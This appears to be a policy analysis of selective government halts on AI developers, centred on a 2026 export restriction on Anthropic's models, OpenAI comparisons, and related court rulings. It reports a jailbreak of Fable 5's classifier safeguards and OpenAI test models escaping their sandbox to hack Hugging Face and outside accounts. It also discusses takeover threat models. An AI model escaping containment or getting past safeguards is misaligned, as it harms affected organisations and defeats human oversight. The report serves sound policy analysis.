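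The extra testing could come from a competitor, which has the skill to find flaws and a reason to look for them. An outsider would see an official safety finding and might never learn who supplied it. For example, press reports revealed that before the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive had given officials a warning based on tests by Amazon's researchers. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it was unclear whether the White House had requested the tests.

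Companies have long given drug regulators evidence against their competitors. Anyone can raise concerns about a drug by sending the FDA a "citizen petition", and makers of brand-name drugs have used these petitions against cheaper generic versions. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* examines one class of petitions, which came overwhelmingly from brand-name firms. The FDA denied 92 percent of those filed between 2011 and 2015. A failed petition can still be profitable if it delays a generic drug, because even a few months' delay can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

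The high rate of denial suggests that the FDA could usually recognize a weak petition after examining it. An AI overseer who feared a catastrophe might halt the model before examining the evidence, so a weak complaint would do more damage. Ignoring competitors' complaints would still be a mistake, since few others have the skill and equipment to find a serious flaw quickly.

Favoritism is hardest to detect when an overseer halts one firm but spares a favored firm whose model has the same flaw. The spared firm gains the customers and time that the halted firm loses. Outsiders see only the order against the halted firm, unless someone runs the same test on both models. Yandle cites a study by Faith, Leavens and Tollison that found this kind of leniency at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. The FTC was less likely to act against firms based in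 the districts of members of Congress who sat on its oversight committees. This evidence is closer to the case of an AI halt than the evidence on bailout money is, because it concerns which firms escaped a burden.

A very strict standard makes it easier for an overseer to spare a favored firm. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the standard applied to its models would halt essentially all new deployments by frontier developers, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If every model fails a standard, the overseer can halt any firm it chooses and truthfully say that firm's model failed.

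An overseer might be lenient toward established firms even if they had not captured it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that learns about products over time under changing political pressure, and asks whether large firms might be protected even when producers have not captured the regulator. Zucker and colleagues, in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, show that a drug regulator may treat the first firms in a market better than later ones, even when the later firms' products are improvements. In their model, this can happen through capture or through consumers' influence. An AI overseer might similarly hesitate to halt an established firm's model that many hospitals use, but act at once against a newcomer's model with the same flaw, even if the established firm had not asked for leniency.

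### Why an overseer must sometimes single out a firm

A law could block all of these routes by forbidding halts on a single firm. The main objection is that some models are more dangerous than others. If thieves copy one developer's model, or one model's safeguards have a fault that the others lack, stopping every developer would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might also hesitate to order such a costly halt, which would leave the faulty model running.

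*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares an AI shutdown with the systems that stop processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. A country would not want to close all its refineries because one was overheating. Even strong critics of the US government's conduct accept the need for a narrow shutdown power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration has not earned the benefit of the doubt, but that the executive branch may still need to act against a single dangerous model.

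Some selectivity is therefore unavoidable, and a rule that always required an industry-wide pause would make the power useless in the most common kind of emergency. But the objection justifies singling out a model only for a danger that comparable models do not share. When two models have the same flaw, the overseer needs another reason to halt only one of them, such as its having ten times as many users or its developer's refusal to fix the flaw.

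### Timing a halt and the value of a delay

An overseer could time a halt on one developer to help a rival's launch. The rival would win the most customers if the halt came in the week it released a similar model. An outsider can easily see that the dates coincide, but to judge whether the overseer chose the timing to help the rival, they also need to know when the overseer first had the evidence for the halt.

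Drug petitions show how hard it is to infer a motive from timing. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes an analysis of 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic drug. Sixty arrived in the last year before the FDA approved the drug, which the analysts took as a sign that the aim was delay, though they acknowledged that some companies might have noticed the problem late. Timing is even weaker evidence of motive for AI halts, because many of the dangers begin when the public gets access, so honest halts will also cluster around launches. A halt would be more suspicious if the overseer had held the evidence for months and acted only when a favored rival was ready to launch.

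The value of a delay depends on what the halt stops. Suppose two developers are level and the research capability of each doubles every three months. One then has to stop its research while the other continues. When it resumes, the other leads by a factor of:

*2^(length of halt ÷ doubling time)*

A halt of 19 days, about as long as the restriction on Anthropic lasted, is roughly a fifth of the three-month doubling time, so it produces a lead of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent. A six-month halt covers two doublings and produces a fourfold lead. If both developers then continue at the old pace, that ratio stays the same indefinitely.

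| | 19-day halt | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Lead when research resumes | About 15 percent | Fourfold |
| Lead from the same delay if capability doubles every six weeks | About a third | Sixteenfold |
| Lead three months after research resumes, if imitation removes half the gap | About 7 percent | Twofold |

Feedback from AI-driven research widens the gap. If better models speed up the work of building their successors, the doubling time shrinks, perhaps from three months to six weeks. The developer that stopped is still 19 days behind, but twice as many doublings now fit into those 19 days, so its rival's lead grows from 15 percent to about a third.

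The developer that is behind can narrow the gap by imitation. It can read its rival's publications, study its products, hire its staff and skip experiments that the rival has shown to be dead ends. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that imitation halves the gap, counted in doublings, within three months, so a fourfold lead (two doublings) shrinks to a twofold lead (one doubling). Imitation works less well against a rival that keeps its best models for its own staff, a practice *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines.

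The figures are illustrative, because there is no agreed scale for measuring research capability. A halted developer could spend 19 days planning experiments and lose less than the formula implies, or it could lose its best researchers to the rival and fall further behind. The example still suggests that a developer can recover from a halt of a few weeks as long as imitation is easy, but might not recover from one of six months.

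A halt on access reduces a developer's sales but not its research time. If its researchers can still use the model, the two developers in the example stay level at first, though lost revenue could later leave the halted one with less money for computing power. A rival that wants customers would therefore prefer a halt on access, while a rival racing to build the most capable model would prefer a halt on research.

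An order restricting access to a model can also interfere with research. Cody (2026) notes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To assess how a halt affected competition, an outsider would have to find out which staff and which customers could still use the model.

A lead can also bring influence over regulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, partly by shaping national and international rules. A developer that gained its lead because a rival was halted would be better placed to influence the next decision about whom to halt.

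### The price of lifting an order

Officials who can lift a halt whenever they like can demand something in return. Some demands are proper. The US government lifted its restriction on Anthropic after the company agreed to additional safeguards, which are relevant to the danger officials had cited. Demanding that the company change how its model discusses politics, or give the government a cheaper contract, would be an abuse. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration could secretly require changes to what models say as a condition of release, although it doesn't report that this has happened.

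Such a bargain benefits the officials and any competitor that escapes the same terms. The developer has little power to refuse while it is losing revenue every day. AIG was in a similar position when it accepted the Fed's terms in 2008. Outsiders would see an announcement of the agreement but could judge its terms only if they were public.

The overseer might also let chosen customers keep access while everyone else loses it. The June 2026 executive order lets developers and the government select "trusted partners" who get covered models early. Just Security points out that the order does not define the term or limit how long early access can last. Early access can give power grid operators and banks the time they need to fix their software before criminals can use the same model to attack it.

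But a bank with early access gains an advantage over banks without it, so the selective treatment spreads from AI developers to the industries that use their models. It could also spread to politics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democratic National Committee. If the overseer published the list of partners, outsiders could look for a pattern, but they would also need the names of rejected applicants.

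The worst misuse would be for officials to take a model away from the public and keep using it themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who study how a small group could use AI to seize power, that the most dangerous capabilities could end up with a few company executives or government officials. Exclusive access could help such a group plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A selective halt would contribute to exclusive access if it stopped all but one developer or ended public access to a model that officials continued to use.

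This danger is much more speculative than the risk of a halt that protects a company's sales. It depends on AI systems powerful enough to replace the many people a coup normally requires, and on a group willing to attempt one. Such a group might ignore the law anyway, but a lawful power to halt would still help it by making its first steps look like ordinary safety decisions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also describes a more direct route, in which the first developer of superintelligent AI uses it to forcibly stop every other AI program.

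### Threats without an order

An overseer can discipline a firm without halting it. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, argues that many payments to politicians are made to avoid harm, although the public sees them as payments for favors. He imagines Congress considering a tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. Brewers would pay politicians as much as they stood to lose in profits from the tax, and the politicians would gain by dropping the idea. McChesney calls this *rent extraction*. It reverses Stigler's account, because the politicians exploit the industry.

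An official could hint that an AI developer's next model may have trouble passing a review, then drop the matter once the developer withdraws a lawsuit or stops criticizing the government. The official gains, and so might a competitor if the developer also delays its product. Outsiders would see the company change its behavior but would have no order to examine or challenge. Baxter's objection to threats from bank supervisors applies here too.

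The Center for American Progress thinks the order against Anthropic had this effect on OpenAI, which limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model two weeks later at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", so he evidently did not want it. That fits the Center's view, but OpenAI might have agreed to the same request before June, so its decision alone does not show whether the order made a difference.

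A leading developer might still prefer a government with wide discretion to one bound by fixed rules. Just Security argues that large companies confident of their access to officials have more to gain from influencing individual decisions than from comprehensive regulation, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. It cites a law firm advising companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. But a large company's access may not last, and being a leading developer did not protect Anthropic in June 2026.

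## Was Anthropic singled out when the US restricted its models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. No similar order against another developer has become public, so the treatment was selective. Whether it was also favoritism depends on how far the facts about the models explain the order. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had been quarreling with the administration for months.

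### An executive order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in that section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

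The order's disclaimer covers only the section on the framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. The department could therefore demand a license ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, though no developer would have guessed this from reading it.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that this model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look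 like hacking.

The government knew about the launch in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said officials did not object. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, a person close to the company said the government had approved the launch. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

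On Thursday Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Axios's Anthropic source, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. Anthropic left the models up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

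The government did not publish the letter, but reporters saw copies. According to a Bloomberg story that News Times (2026) republished, Anthropic needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

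Officials probably expected the export restriction to take Fable 5 off the market for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted this outcome and used export law because it was the tool they had. Their demand that afternoon for Anthropic to take the models down altogether supports this argument.

### What an "is-informed" letter is

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for exports that did not need one before. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A public rule often follows. The letters usually concern sales to particular customers in China, and Lutnick's was the first to cover every foreigner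 in the world.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which an expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used before. The second was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives concern about this a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every country. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

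As with section 13(3) in 2008, officials were using a power with no past cases for comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but not necessarily is-informed letters.

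This is weak evidence that officials departed from normal procedure to hurt Anthropic, because the procedure for these letters is always minimal. But it meant that no other department had to endorse the judgment that Anthropic's models were different from other companies' models.

### The government's case

The best argument for treating Anthropic differently is that its model was more dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. In principle, that rule could apply to any developer.

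It is also a reply to the complaint that every model has jailbreaks, because the harm a jailbreak can do depends on how capable the model is. A hacker who strips the safeguards from Fable 5 gets something close to Mythos 5. When a credible company reports a flaw in those safeguards two days after launch, an official cannot tell in an afternoon how much worse the flaw might become.

Officials also say they tried to avoid an order. According to Fortune, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a secondhand summary of press reports, gives a softer account in which Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Nobody could have fixed the flaw in 90 minutes, but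 Anthropic could have paused access, since it did so within five hours of getting the letter.

Officials were worried about more than the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organizations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

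This concern helps explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, even though the public could not use that model and the jailbreak involved the safeguards on Fable 5.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order, said that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

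Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that some, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in total, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but officials could easily repeat them, so a false claim is unlikely. Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, though it is unclear how many of them had read the report.

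Anthropic also explained why a small jailbreak does not necessarily lead to a large one. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still obtains only harmless help. It says the jailbreak in Amazon's report obtained only this kind of help. Nobody had found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

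The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic argued persuasively that the jailbreak released little that a hacker could not already get elsewhere. Officials were worried about what the next one might release, and Anthropic conceded in its statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. That is a good reason for caution with a very capable model, but it was an equally good reason on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

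### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off the market.

This order of events fits the idea that officials were worried separately about who had Mythos 5 and about Fable 5's safeguards. A list dealt with the first worry, while Anthropic was still working on a new classifier to address the second. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

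Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic says it will also give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

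As far as the public can tell, these demands all concern security, not the company's politics. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When House members asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place on the day of the order, which is awkward for the government.

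### GPT-5.6 as a comparator

The best evidence that Anthropic was not singled out came two weeks after the order, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 partners got access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

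GPT-5.6 was a reasonable comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model's strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. So officials stepped in again when another company's model came near the level they had named. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from the news that Anthropic was the first example of a new policy rather than a special case.

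Officials did not treat the two companies identically, however:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Form | A license requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers | About 20 partners |
| Time until general release | 19 days | 13 days |
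| Flaw that officials cited | A jailbreak | None made public |

Officials made requests of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI complied but Anthropic did not. The order to Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence that it was singled out than it first appears. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

Even so, OpenAI had an easier choice, because holding back a launch disrupts a business less than recalling a product that people already use. It also made its decision knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. Yet when officials ended their limits on GPT-5.6 in July, a White House official insisted that no permission "is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).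 Given Kessler's statement, a company would be unwise to rely on that assurance.

On 12 June, the most comparable model was GPT-5.5, which was already on the market and could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Digital Today reports that Anthropic considered GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos on part of a cybersecurity benchmark. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5 and, according to the same story, had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. This difference in treatment is defensible if Mythos was well ahead overall, but officials never published the measurements needed to check that.

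In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer, whether the department had judged every model against the same standard, and what the results were (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A full answer would settle most of this dispute.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks had separately called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to capture its regulators.

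So at least some officials had a motive for punishing Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks had written a denial of any connection between the export controls and the earlier disputes, but he would presumably have denied it in either case. Officials' actions are better evidence. They had worked with Anthropic on Mythos in the spring, and they restored both models within three weeks on terms that another developer could probably have accepted. An administration determined to ruin the company could have done it much more harm.

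The restriction could still have been a punishment even though it was short, and hostility could also have affected officials' decisions less deliberately. Officials who distrust a company may give it 90 minutes where they would give another company a week. They may also mistake its chief executive's request to see the evidence for arrogance. The breadth of the first letter is consistent with this. It cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers and, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, security teams in allied countries. Two weeks later, officials found a list of approved organizations sufficient.

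### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Amazon sells access to other developers' models as well, and its Bedrock platform was one of the ways partners reached GPT-5.6.

This mixture of interests makes a plot against Anthropic hard to believe. Amazon partly owned Anthropic and stood to lose a great deal if the order damaged it. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other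 companies. These details come from sources familiar with Amazon, who have a reason to present the company favorably.

If they are right, Amazon raised a concern about the whole industry and the government acted against only one firm. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. The NSA's earlier lobbying makes Kessler's account more believable, although the timing suggests that the call at least determined when officials acted.

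Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. If any were frontier developers, they had more to gain from the order than Amazon did.

### What officials did after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an incident worse than a jailbreak, in which models it was testing escaped from their *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later said that the models had also got into four accounts on outside services.

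The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to Altman that one of the models was unreleased, and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. OpenAI had been due to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the government's review.

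After OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, the White House first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Members of Congress introduced a bill to create a federal shutdown power. In September, after several more hacks by AI agents, Trump was still defending a hands-off approach to regulation (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). No order halting OpenAI's models has become public, but is-informed letters are private, so outsiders can't be certain that none was issued.

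OpenAI's case looks more serious on the facts that a halt should address. Its models had broken into another company, whereas Amazon's researchers had shown only that Anthropic's Fable 5 could help someone find minor flaws. Yet the US gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its restrictions, while OpenAI was made subject to monitoring.

Some of the difference in treatment has a reasonable explanation. The break-in happened during internal testing, so a license requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented it. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself after the attack was over, whereas Fable 5 was still on sale when officials acted. The June executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but an accident during a test may not be that kind of crime.

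The law does not fully explain the difference in treatment. Lutnick's letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so on its own reading of the law the department could have restricted OpenAI's foreign staff in the same way. The difference may simply be that Anthropic's case came first and the outcry in June taught officials that such orders do damage, much as officials in 2008 learned from Lehman's collapse before they lent to AIG.

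This is the hardest of the comparisons for the government to explain. Officials were much more patient with OpenAI in July than they had been in June with Anthropic, a rival the administration had fought with. The greater hacking ability of Anthropic's models and the company's refusal to pause are enough to explain why officials acted against it in June, but they don't explain the patience with OpenAI. The comparison doesn't establish a motive either, because no document or witness has connected the June letter to the Pentagon dispute, and two developers are too few to make a pattern.

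### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Nobody has published a good measurement of the commercial damage. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, the available revenue figures are about two and a half months apart, so they cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Customers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to become dependent on it.

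The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated, before and after the ban, what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after its planned stock market listing. Its median forecast rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion because of SpaceX's successful listing. Its pessimistic forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, which it attributed partly to the ban. These are one firm's guesses about how investors might react, not estimates of lost sales, and it made the later ones while the models were still offline.

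### The secret testing framework

At the end of June, Anthropic asked for rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer, and Kessler pointed to the executive order as the current framework. The order's 60 days ran out at the start of August. That month, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, but that many of its details were confidential.

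Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could use a published hacking test to train their models to pass it, and attackers might learn from it. But officials could reveal which companies' models they had tested, and whether each scored above or below the threshold, without giving away the test. Until they do, a developer that receives the next letter can't find out whether a competitor's model got the same result.

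## Could a court stop a halt aimed at a disfavored developer?

A halted developer can ask a US court to lift the order by arguing that officials were punishing it for speech, had no good reason to treat it differently from its rivals, or lacked the legal power to act. All of these arguments are hard to win when officials justify the halt on national security grounds. The best evidence of how judges respond comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion from Pentagon work, which began three months before the June restriction.

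### What a halted developer would have to prove

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for protected speech. In federal courts in California, the company must show that it engaged in such speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech, but not by proving only that it could have. Motive is usually the hardest part for the company to prove, because an official who wants to punish a critic can write an order that mentions only safety.

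People mostly invoke the guarantee of equal protection against discrimination by race or sex, but it can also help a single victim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from Grace Olech before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from other owners. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one". Such a plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

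Strips of land are easy to compare, but a developer would have to find a rival with a similar model, and almost any plausible difference in safety would count as a rational basis for treating the two differently. The Supreme Court also ruled out class-of-one claims by government employees in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). It reasoned that some decisions depend on so many individual judgments that unequal results are unavoidable, such as a police officer's choice to stop one speeding driver out of many. Government lawyers would argue that a halt is also this kind of decision.

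A developer that defied a halt might face criminal charges, as Lutnick's June letter threatened, and could then claim selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges asked to see prosecutors' files. They showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused the request because the defendants had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. A developer would similarly need evidence that officials had spared a comparable rival before a court would order prosecutors to open their files. That evidence may be impossible to get when officials score models in a classified process.

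A developer can more easily challenge inconsistent treatment under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. An agency that treats similar firms differently has to give an adequate reason, and the developer doesn't have to prove a bad motive. But judges normally look only at the record the agency compiled, which may contain nothing about a rival's model.

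The Constitution also bans *bills of attainder*, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. This would matter if Congress halted one developer by name. However, a law can name a company to prevent future harm. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld on that basis a ban on government use of software from the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab. The attainder clause restrains legislatures, so it offers little protection against an order from a cabinet secretary.

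### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the Pentagon dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

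On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

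Officials completed the paperwork afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press as part of the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

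Hegseth used two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product the government buys. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

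| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the 2010-act designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor ban while the case continued | 17 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the 2018-act designation | 30 |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims | 171 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the 2018-act designation by two votes to one | 200 |

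### Why the two courts disagreed

The government told Lin that the dispute concerned a contract, not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. It said it had lost trust in the company, that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about security.

Anthropic replied that officials were punishing it for its public stance and had given it no chance to respond. It also submitted evidence that it could not see, change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence. By the summer, the government had stopped raising the concern that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation, which had been central to Michael's memo, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier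 than any other "black box" model.

That concession left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors, and Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and officials' own posts had tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric. Their behavior also did not suggest that they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and the government later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

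Lin also found procedural failures. A Pentagon regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering. The 2010 statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters discussed none. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

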